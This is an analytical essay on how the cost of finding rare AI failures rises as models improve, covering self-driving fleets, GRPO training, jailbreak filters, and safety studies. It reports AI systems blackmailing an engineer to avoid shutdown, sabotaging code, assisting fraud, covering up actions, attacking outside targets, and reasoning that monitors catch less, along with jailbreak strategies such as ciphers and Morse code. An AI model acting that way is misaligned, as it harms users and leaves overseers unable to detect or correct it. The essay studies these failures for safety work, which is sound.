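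Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to detect deception. Without it, the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. With errors of this size, an outsider could notice a tenfold increase in a common kind of misbehaviour but couldn't confirm that a correction had reduced a rate by a fifth.

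### Driving fleets

Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate for self-driving cars would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation.

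Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). At that pace, driving the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate a death rate would take about 42 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so an equally precise estimate of an injury rate close to that of human drivers would take 125 million miles, or about seven months.

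Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company turns this mileage into corrections:

1. A program called the Critic examines the driving logs and flags poor driving.
2. Another step generates better ways of handling each flagged situation, which become training data.
3. The company tests the retrained driving software in simulation, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone.
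4. If the software passes a separate safety review, Waymo installs it in the cars.

The company also uses reports from riders and local communities, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains.

*WOD-E2E* (2025), a public collection of difficult driving situations from Waymo's cars, shows how little of the logged mileage is useful for finding failures. An automated filter searched 6.39 million miles of logs and selected 6,888 miles that seemed to contain rare situations. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, or about one mile in 3,100 of the full logs. Even these miles contain only unusual situations, most of which the car may have handled well.

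Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But the company builds the Critic, the driving software and the simulator from the same underlying AI model. This saves work and lets an improvement in one benefit the others, but it may also give all three the same weaknesses. If the model misinterprets a situation, the car may handle it badly, the Critic may not flag the error, and the simulator may reproduce the misinterpretation.

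Tesla's supervised miles far outnumber Waymo's, but human drivers prevent many of the failures in them. When a driver takes over, the log usefully flags the takeover but doesn't record what the car would have done next. Waymo argues that driving without anyone at the wheel reveals situations that human drivers "might unconsciously smooth over". Electrek reports that Tesla claims one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, while its robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles. The two counts define a crash differently, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the human drivers contribute, but it does show why a developer can't treat supervised and driverless miles as the same kind of trial.

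### Failures that the logs miss

Waymo's school bus violations were discovered partly through cameras that Waymo didn't own. After an incident in Atlanta, the Austin school district reviewed footage from its buses and found 20 cases since August 2025 in which a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped bus, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The cameras had also recorded thousands of violations by other vehicles, mostly human-driven, according to School Bus Fleet. When Waymo announced its recall in December, it said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. The bus cameras recorded more violations after that, and by late January the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026).

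The people at risk were children outside the car, who had no button to press to report a problem, and passengers might not have noticed anything wrong. In such cases, a developer needs reports from people who don't use the product, and gets them only if someone happens to see the failure.

A chatbot's failure may not be visible in any single message. OpenAI says in a later post on sensitive conversations that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages or hidden in ordinary exchanges. A grader that looks only for an obviously bad reply can miss a failure spread over replies that each seem harmless. Reading whole conversations would help, but it costs more per trial.

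#### Private conversations

A developer may not be allowed to use the logs that contain a failure. For the ChatGPT part of their study, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, and the coding tool Codex. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

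Much of the coding assistant's work would fall into these excluded groups, and professional programmers may well ask for secret checks more often than other users. If 80% of the failures occur in conversations that the developer cannot read, the developer can collect only a fifth of them. The observed failure rate will also be too low if the readable conversations contain a smaller share of risky requests. More traffic of the same kind would supply more failures but would not reduce this bias.

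#### Uses that do not exist yet

Logs record what people did with the previous model, so they lack the new requests people make when a model gains a tool or becomes good enough for a new job. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after such a jump in abilities. World events and the seasons also change what users do. A fleet of self-driving cars that enters a city during the summer holidays will encounter few school buses until term starts, however many miles it drives.

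### When waiting costs too much

The price of a failure in the logs includes the harm it does. Suppose each failure does h dollars of harm, and replaying one old conversation with a new model costs c dollars to run. Screening and expert review cost the same in both cases. Finding a failure by replay takes c/p dollars' worth of extra runs, so replay is cheaper than waiting for users to meet the failure if

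h > c/p.

At half a cent per run, the harm has to exceed 50 cents at a failure rate of 1%, $500 at one in 100,000, and $50,000 at one in ten million. If each run is a one-dollar agent session, the threshold at one in 100,000 is $100,000. For minor failures, the logs therefore become relatively cheaper as the model improves. The comparison assumes that the old conversations can trigger the failure and that the developer corrects what the replay finds before releasing the model.

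The people who suffer the harm are usually not the ones who save the money. A developer who counts only its own costs will wait too long, unless lawsuits or regulators make it pay for the harm.

Some failures are too harmful to wait for them to appear in deployment logs, however much waiting would save. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) describe the death of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after repeatedly confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. His family discovered the conversations and sued OpenAI, and seven other plaintiffs sued the company in the following months. OpenAI then refined its models and set up a committee of experts on users' well-being.

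If halving a failure rate takes 200 failures, a developer relying on logs alone could halve the rate of a fatal failure only after 200 deaths. The developer has to look for such failures in tests, simulations and adversarial searches instead, even if each one costs far more to find. Despite its mileage, Waymo says it is impossible to find every unusual situation on the road, and it uses simulation to look for some of the rarest before its cars encounter them.

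## How much a model learns from one failure

A confirmed failure is worth more if training on it removes more of the remaining failures. At the earlier price of $1,040 per failure, halving the coding assistant's failure rate costs $208,000 if it takes 200 failures. A better training method that needed only 20 would reduce that to about $21,000, the same saving as finding each failure for a tenth of the price. But with some training methods, most of the work is wasted when failures are rare.

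### When every attempt succeeds

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, one training step goes as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
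3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt was than the others in its group:

   advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If 15 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.26 and the one failure has an advantage of −3.87, so the failure has by far the largest effect of any attempt. If all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 16 fail. As *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes, the chance of such a silent group is

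(1 − p)ᴳ + pᴳ,

where p is the failure rate on the task and G is the number of attempts.

| Failure rate on the task | Silent groups of 16 | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 20 |
| 1% | 85.1% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | about 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.98% | about 100,000 |

Larger groups do not solve this. A useful group needs at least one failure, so if the failure rate is p, getting a useful group takes at least 1/p attempts on average, whatever the group size. Repeating the same task until there is at least one success and one failure does not help either. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, which is about 10 at a failure rate of 10% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

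Real training sets mix easy and hard tasks, so useful groups disappear more gradually. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that the share of silent groups rises as a model improves but levels off below 100%, because the model still sometimes fails some tasks.

#### Moving attempts to other tasks

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025), a training system by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It discards silent groups and tries more tasks until the batch contains only useful groups. Adding it to a system that already had four other improvements raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. Total training time hardly increased, because the model needed fewer training steps.

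Other teams have found dynamic sampling less worthwhile. In training *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a model that judges image quality, 15.75% of groups were silent. Dynamic sampling replaced them all and slightly improved accuracy, but it took about 1.9 times as many attempts and 40% more time per pass through the data, so the team went back to ordinary GRPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found that the method required more computation without reliably improving results. According to the paper, this is because dynamic sampling can remove a task's correct answers and leave only inferior ones, but DAPO discards only whole groups.

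Dynamic sampling runs silent groups in full before discarding them. GRESO uses the results of earlier rounds to predict which tasks will be uninformative and skips them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a separate program to estimate each task's difficulty before the model attempts it. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a group partway through if all its attempts seem likely to get the same result. Prompt Replay, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes, stores informative tasks and mixes them into later batches.

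All of these methods spend more of the budget on tasks where the model still fails fairly often, but they cannot make the model fail more often on a given task.

#### Starting from an old mistake

Failure-prefix conditioning does make the model fail more often on the same task. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, have the model continue from the opening of one of its own wrong answers:

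1. Run the model many times on each problem, and keep the problems that it nearly always solves but has failed at least once.
2. Take one failed attempt at each problem and cut it off at 10% of its length, at 20%, and so on up to 90%.
3. Have the model continue from each of these openings 32 times, and choose the opening from which it succeeds closest to half the time.
4. Train the model by reinforcement learning, starting every attempt at that problem from the chosen opening.

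At a failure rate of 50%, only about one group of 16 in 33,000 is silent.

The researchers ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model 128 times on each of 7,500 mathematics problems. It never failed on 2,455 of them and failed between one and seven times on another 2,147. The table shows the average score on five mathematics tests after different kinds of training.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
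| The 2,147 problems, from the beginning | 40.7% |
| All 7,500 problems, from the beginning | 40.9% |
| 2,147 new problems that the model solves about half the time | 44.0% |
| The 2,147 problems, from failed openings | 44.5% |

The score for the new problems rose to 44.4% when the researchers allowed longer answers. A rare failure on an old problem was therefore about as useful as a new problem of ideal difficulty. Training longer on the same openings brought no further gain, but a second round of training on new failures from the improved model raised the score to 45.0%.

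Suppose a model fails on a task once in 1,000 attempts. Producing ten useful groups would normally take about 10,000 attempts. With failure-prefix conditioning, it takes about 1,450: 1,000 to find one failure, 288 to choose how much of it to use as the opening, and 160 for the groups. The developer can also skip the 288 attempts and use the first half of every failed attempt as the opening, which gave a score of 44.3%.

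Finding the first failure still takes as many attempts as before. In the experiment, the developer could learn nothing from the 2,455 problems without a failure, and all the failures studied were common enough to appear within 128 attempts. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues name more efficient ways of sampling rare failures as a goal for future work, and the importance sampling methods described earlier could be one.

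#### When the inputs are fixed

Someone who wants a model to be good at mathematics in general can replace easy problems with harder ones. RLVE, for example, adjusts the difficulty of its problems to the model's ability. The coding assistant's developer has less freedom because the inputs that matter are users' requests. Harder programming tasks would help only if what the model learned from them carried over to checking secrets.

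When the inputs are fixed, skipping tasks helps if the failures are concentrated in a few requests. If a tenth of the requests cause all the failures, and the developer can tell which ones, ignoring the rest cuts the computation needed for a useful group to a tenth. If the assistant fails equally rarely on every request, skipping doesn't help. Failure-prefix conditioning can help in both cases because it keeps the original requests. It trains the model on half-written answers that the model seldom produces, though it has produced each one at least once.

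### The curse of rarity

Rare failures can also make training noisier. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes this problem for a car learning to avoid crashes. Each training step averages over many examples to estimate the gradient, which determines how the model's weights change. The contributions from uneventful driving average out to zero in the long run, but they add random noise to each estimate.

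Let X be one example's contribution to the gradient, μ the average of X, and ρ the share of examples that are safety-critical. The variance per example is

E[X²] − μ² if the program uses every example, and

ρ E[X²] − μ² if it sets the uneventful ones to zero.

Both versions have the same average, but the first has at least 1/ρ times the variance. If one example in a million is critical, the program needs at least a million times as many examples to estimate the gradient equally well. This assumes that uneventful examples are as noisy as critical ones, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training. GRPO avoids much of this noise because a silent group has no effect on the average, but it still has few groups to learn from.

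One remedy is to train only on critical examples, as Feng, Sun and colleagues did when they removed uneventful moments from the training of their simulated vehicles. But it can be hard to decide which examples are critical. Crashes alone aren't enough, because the model also needs near misses, just as GRPO needs both a success and a failure in each group. Even a recording of a crash may be uneventful until another driver does something dangerous.

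For the coding assistant, a near miss might be a run in which the model first writes the insecure comparison, then replaces it with a secure one. A grader that checks only the final answer for insecure code would discard such runs.

### Making variants of a failure

A developer can also turn one failure into many training examples by having a language model write variants of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, such as hiding a harmful request in a cipher or spreading it over a long conversation. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants of each example, in the same style but with different harmful requests. The team used these variants, together with harmless requests, to train a filter that checks what users send to the model.

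The filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and by a factor of more than 15 when the attackers altered their strategies, for example by switching to Morse code. Training the filter on 1,000 variants per strategy, instead of repeated copies of the original examples, lowered the average success rate across both kinds of attack from 12% to about 1.3%. At one cent each, 1,000 variants cost $10, about 1% of the price of one of the coding assistant's rare failures.

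Filters that learn this way have since gone into commercial use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Chinese security company Sangfor. The system turns at least 30 examples of a new threat into about 4,000 training samples. It adapts in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over. A similar filter, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new type of attack, but up to 38 for the most difficult.

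Variants do not reduce the number of trials needed to find the original failures. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, collecting 30 examples takes about three million trials. A filter's task is also easier than the coding assistant's, because a filter only has to recognise an attack. The coding assistant has to write a correct program, so every variant needs a correct answer that someone or something has checked.

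#### Which variants to make

If all the variants of a failure call for the same correction, the model may learn to apply it everywhere. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes a system, Forge, that generates four kinds of variant to avoid this. Forge first works out a general description of what went wrong. In one test, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, but missed one because it read only the first page of results. Later it accepted only two of ten qualifying payment requests on Venmo for the same reason. Forge recorded both as one failure mode, incomplete search through pages of results, and then wrote new examples of it.

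For the insecure comparison, the four kinds might be:

| Kind of variant | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Apply the correction in a new setting | A different language, checking a session key |
| Negative | Show where the correction does not belong | Comparing two colour names |
| Boundary | Change only the detail that decides the answer | The same code, but the compared value is public |
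| Stress | Add distractions | One secret check among 50 ordinary comparisons |

A separate program checks that each of Forge's examples is valid and tests the intended failure mode. In three comparisons with equal training budgets, adding these examples improved GRPO's results by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Variants can make a correction look better than it is if some of them end up in the test set. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model whose developers generate variants of difficult features such as merged table cells. To keep the test fair, they always keep an original document and its variants together, either in training or in testing.

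### Repairing a cause instead of a case

Variants cover more of a failure mode but may not remove its cause. Anthropic faced this problem after it released Claude 4. In fictional test scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses three possible causes. Safety training may have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour may have spread from training in other skills, or safety training may not have covered situations of this kind.

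The team concluded that the gap in safety training was mostly responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the test scenarios gave the model control of tools such as email. Further reinforcement learning improved the model's behaviour, which was evidence against the other two explanations. The team then added descriptions of tools to its existing safety exercises, although the model never needed the tools. Behaviour in the test scenarios improved slightly but significantly faster than with the original exercises.

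Chang and colleagues call this kind of correction proactive because it addresses one suspected cause of several failures. The correction required experiments to identify the cause, but no further examples of blackmail.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of teaching the model to behave better. They first generated scenarios similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had the chance to misbehave but didn't. This had surprisingly little effect. Responses in which the model also discussed its ethical reasons worked much better. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked best.

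| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour | Halvings of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% | – |
| Resisting a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% | 0.6 |
| Resisting it and explaining why | 29 million tokens | about 3% | 2.9 |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% | 4.5 |
| Advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% | 4.5 |

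The advice was as effective as 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test, and none of the advice contained the failure that the team wanted to correct. The quality of the answers mattered. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to follow its constitution more closely. When the team left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%.

The constitution describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. The version published in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas the previous one listed separate principles. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents discussing the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such training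 persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic tested the role of reasons more directly with model spec midtraining, in which a model reads an explanation of its intended values before it trains on examples of behaviour. Two groups of models read different explanations of the same preferences about cheese, then trained on identical examples of those preferences. The groups then showed different preferences in areas such as literature, transport and art, so the explanations affected what the models learned from the examples.

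#### Does the lesson carry over?

A correction is more valuable if it also works in situations that the training did not cover. In a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on test-like scenarios. There is similar evidence from Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiments because the two models also differ in other ways.

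The measured rates fell from 22% to about 1%, but it is unclear how much such training would reduce a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. Principles may also help less with technical mistakes. For example, training a model to protect users' secrets may not teach it that an ordinary comparison leaks them.

New kinds of misbehaviour also keep appearing. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data in simulated work. Their study did not test training on principles, but it shows why a score of zero on the blackmail test is not enough. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their own tests cover a limited set of situations. Training on reasons can work without examples of a failure, but the developer still has to look for failures to find out whether the training worked.

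### Side effects of narrow fixes

A correction can cause new failures, and these matter more as the original failure becomes rarer. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests. A new filter stops all of these answers but also blocks one harmless request in 10,000, or about ten for each harmful answer it prevents. This may be worthwhile if the harmful answers are dangerous enough, but not if they are merely rude. To show that a filter blocks fewer than one harmless request in 100,000, developers would need to test it on about 300,000 harmless requests without a single block.

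All five defences that Peng and colleagues tried made the system refuse more harmless requests, although the increase was minimal for the filter trained on variants. The comparison somewhat favoured that filter, because its training included harmless requests from the same collection the team used to measure refusals. Ming and colleagues try to prevent excessive blocking by making half the training samples harmless. When the threat is a new harmful topic, these harmless samples are all about that topic. For example, a filter that blocks help with gambling is also trained on texts that discourage gambling, so it can't succeed by blocking every mention of it.

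Failure-prefix conditioning helps a model recover from a wrong start to its answer, but it also makes the model benefit less from a correct one. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues gave models the first 30% of a wrong answer and measured how often they still solved the problem. The original model's success rate fell by 12.0 percentage points, and the trained model's fell by 6.5. When the models were given the first 30% of a correct answer, the original model's success rate rose by 20.0 points and the trained model's by only 12.1, though the training still improved overall accuracy.

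A model can also generalize from mistakes in its training examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) trained models on ten sets of 1,000 answers, each set with one kind of subtle flaw. Training on a set increased that kind of flaw most, but it also increased others. Every answer in these sets was flawed, so a few bad examples among many good ones would presumably do less damage. Even so, a developer who generates thousands of variants from one badly corrected failure could teach the model other kinds of mistakes besides the original one.

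Developers therefore need to test for failures that the correction was not meant to affect. The Xiaomi team runs a separate check for errors outside the patterns it has just targeted. Rare side effects take many tests to find, because the developer has to look for them across all kinds of requests.

A narrow fix can also make the test that revealed a problem worse at detecting it, while the problem remains. Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test improved Claude's score on it but did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak, but risky when the failure is a symptom of a broader problem.

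## The argument that correction loops stop scaling

The rising price of failures suggests a general argument that correction loops will work less and less well as models improve. It has four premises:

1. Failure rates keep falling on the inputs that matter.
2. Each further halving of a failure rate needs new confirmed failures, and not far fewer than the last halving did.
3. The cost of a confirmed failure rises roughly in proportion to 1/p, whatever the source.
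4. Budgets, traffic and automation grow more slowly than that cost.

If all four are true, each halving of the failure rate takes longer than the last, and the loop slows toward a halt. With a constant budget and the same number of failures needed each time, every halving takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the tenth takes almost 43 years.

### Are failure rates still falling?

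OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's September 2026 model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, both models used simulated tools to redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. An automated monitor for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, raised 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The table compares this result with others from the same document.

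| Measure | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 1.1 halvings |
| Unintended outcomes in deliberately tricky office tasks | 8.0% | 3.0% | 1.4 halvings |
| Hidden instructions in outside material that hijacked the model | 3.77% | 0.21% | 4.2 halvings |
| False data labels in a test by the auditor Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% | 7.7 halvings |
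| Signs of noticing a test in replayed coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% | Rose 3.4-fold |

Astra improved least on the replayed tasks, which are the closest to ordinary use. It also got worse in some ways, such as searching for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. Some serious misbehaviour remained. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

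Flags may have fallen partly because the monitor detected less of the misbehaviour. The monitor relies on the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's, flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved just as often. OpenAI also checked whether Astra was behaving well because it had noticed the test. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of noticing, but this check does not cover misbehaviour that never appears in the reasoning. Apollo considers its own low rates weak evidence, partly because Astra voiced suspicion of a test in at least 41% of samples.

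Anthropic's results are uneven too. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, had the best score yet on an outside test of resistance to hidden instructions, but Anthropic rated its overall alignment slightly below that of the earlier Mythos Preview. Some of its responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. Anthropic dealt with this mostly by changing the standing instructions in its chat product, which needs no training. In September, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, the company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

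In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. The newest models broke the customer service rules much less often. But overall reliability improved only slightly, even though accuracy rose a lot, and models often solved a task in some runs but not others.

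This is weaker evidence against falling failure rates than it sounds, because the study deliberately separates reliability from accuracy. If a model solves a task in a share s of its runs, its consistency score on that task is

(2s − 1)².

A model that never solves a task gets a perfect score of 1. If it improves to solving the task four times in five, its score drops to 0.36, even though it fails far less often. The study is also too small to measure rare failures. Even 825 runs of the assistant tasks without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.4%. The study does show that agents still fail often on hard tasks, where a developer can find failures cheaply.

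#### Longer tasks

Agents also fail more often when people give them longer tasks. If each step fails with probability s, independently of the others, a task of n steps contains at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, a 100-step task fails about 1% of the time and a 10,000-step task about 63% of the time. If tasks double in length whenever the failure rate per step halves, users see about as many failed tasks as before.

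The chance that an attack succeeds also grows with repeated attempts. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario and succeeded in 27.0% of scenarios against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If every scenario were equally difficult, a single attempt would succeed 2.1% of the time against Sol and 0.6% against Astra.

Longer tasks keep the failure rate per task high, but they don't make failures any cheaper to find, because the developer pays for every step. If a model fails once in every 10,000 steps, finding a failure takes 10,000 steps on average, whether the model takes them in 10,000 one-step tasks or 100 tasks of 100 steps each. Halving the failure rate per step doubles the number of steps needed.

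New abilities do bring failures that are easy to find, at least at first, as the supply-chain attacks showed. The premise that failure rates keep falling is therefore fairly safe for particular failures a developer keeps working on, but much less safe for a model's failures overall.

### Does each halving take as many failures?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described a more hopeful pattern on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He called progress a "march of nines", where a system that works 90% of the time has one nine and a system that works 99% of the time has two. In his experience, each nine takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there. Each additional nine is a tenfold reduction in failures, or about 3.3 halvings, so Tesla's failure rate would have halved every six to nine months.

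The argument fails if the total cost of each additional nine of reliability stays the same, because halving the failure rate then never becomes more expensive. This happens when all failure modes are equally common and the developer fixes each one the first time it appears. If the developer instead has to see a fixed number of failures to halve the rate, each nine takes ten times as many trials as the one before.

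But Karpathy was recalling his experience and was unsure even of the number of nines. He also didn't say what he counted as work. Tesla's engineers may have put in the same effort for each nine while finding failures took more and more miles of customer driving. His account would then be compatible with a steep rise in the number of trials.

Others have described the march of nines as requiring increasing effort. Ojha, in *Building Ghosts, Not Summoning God*, says that each nine takes roughly the same effort, then calls this an "exponential law" under which every step becomes harder. Both descriptions can be right if the first refers to the work per nine and the second to the work per failure prevented. Going from 90% to 99% prevents nine failures per 100 trials, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only 0.9. If both steps take the same work, preventing each failure takes ten times as much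 work in the second step.

The source of such claims also matters, because a company that sells training data or labelling benefits when developers believe that each additional nine of reliability will take far more data than the last. Karpathy, who was building an education company at the time of the interview, had no such interest.

Better training can also reduce the number of failures needed. As the last section described, Anthropic cut one kind of misbehaviour from 22% to about 1% with training examples that contained none of it. But a single improvement of this kind only postpones the problem. If each halving costs twice as much as the last, a method that needs F times fewer failures pays for

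log₂ F

further halvings before the cost is back where it started. A tenfold saving pays for 3.3 halvings, or one nine. To keep the cost level indefinitely, the number of failures needed has to halve every time the failure rate does. The training experiments in the last section mostly began with failure rates of around 1% or more, so they don't show whether this can continue when failures are a thousand times rarer.

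### Does every source become more expensive?

The least secure of the four claims is that costs rise as 1/p whatever the source. The table compares the four sources at three failure rates, using the earlier prices and the detector from the section on deployment logs. That detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. Under these assumptions, ordinary testing costs $23 per confirmed failure at a failure rate of 1%, $353 at 0.01% and $33,400 at 0.0001%.

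The price calculations also assume that importance sampling makes failures 100 times as common, capped at half of all trials, and that active learning cuts the detector's false alarms 100-fold. They leave out the cost of setting up either method. For adversarial search, they assume that one in 20 attempts by a security engineer still succeeds.

| | Importance sampling | Adversarial search | Active learning | Deployment logs |
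|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves | Trials and labels | Trials and labels | Labels | The cost of running the model |
| Price at p = 1% (calculated) | $20 | $100 | $21 | $23 plus harm |
| Price at p = 0.01% (calculated) | $23 | $100 | $133 | $298 plus harm |
| Price at p = 0.0001% (calculated) | $353 | $100 | $11,400 | $27,800 plus harm |
| What it needs | A test for the failure and a way to make it more common | Searchers who can still provoke it | Known failures or a good description | Heavy traffic and permission to read it |
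| What it misses | Routes to the failure that the proposal rarely samples | Failures that no searcher thinks of | Failures that the detector confidently passes | Failures that nobody flags, and future uses |
| Lowest rate shown (measured) | 1 in a billion for words in short texts; about 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers | About 1 in 50,000, for injurious sentences in stories | 0.63% of answers, for unsafe answers | Under 1 in a million, for cover-ups in coding sessions |

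Some of the measured rates are stronger evidence than others. The figure for logs comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Rathod's (2026) summary of the card, automated monitoring found cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. That figure excludes any cover-ups the monitor missed. For active learning, the lowest rate is the lowest that researchers have tested on a language model's failures, and the method may also work at lower rates.

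#### Savings that grow with rarity

In the table, importance sampling at a failure rate of 0.0001% costs as much as ordinary testing at 0.01%. This hundredfold saving offsets 6.6 halvings of the failure rate, but the cost still rises as failures become rarer. The best result from Kim and colleagues, a 156-fold saving on arithmetic problems, would offset 7.3 halvings. Pernice and Aranguri used logit-path extrapolation to estimate how often a four-billion-parameter model showed rare harmful behaviour. They needed 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling, which offsets 4.9 halvings.

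A more serious objection is that some savings are larger for rarer failures. Yang and colleagues needed only 128 samples from a trained proposal to roughly estimate an event's rate, even for events rarer than one in 10 million. Typically, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. The cost depended mainly on how hard the proposal was to train, and that difficulty need not rise as 1/p. A good search signal alone was not enough, since a rival method that makes small changes to sampled texts and keeps those that score well found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

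Yang and colleagues knew exactly which words they were looking for. The interpretability company Goodfire has proposed a method, model diff amplification, that does not need to know the failure in advance. It exaggerates whatever the latest round of training changed. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the method replaces each score with

after + α(after − before),

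where "before" and "after" are the scores from the model before and after training, and α sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose a failure depends on one token, and training accidentally raised its probability from one in 100 million to one in a million. With α = 1, the probability becomes about one in 10,000, and with α = 2, about one in 100. A person reading a few hundred answers could then notice a failure that nobody had thought to look for.

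The formula also shows which failures this method will miss. If training left a failure's probability unchanged, the method has no change to exaggerate. If training made the failure rarer without eliminating it, as a partly successful correction does, the method makes it rarer still. The method is therefore better suited to finding the side effects of a correction than to finding what remains of the original failure.

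#### What happens to the price of a search

The constant $100 for adversarial search is the least realistic entry in the table, because the developer trains the model on whatever the search finds. OpenAI used an automated attacker to train Astra against hidden instructions. In its own tests, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, so an attacker that needed about 27 attempts per success now needs about 476. The cost of finding a failure therefore rose 18-fold, in proportion to 1/p if p is the failure rate under attack. At one cent per attempt, though, it rose only from 27 cents to $4.76.

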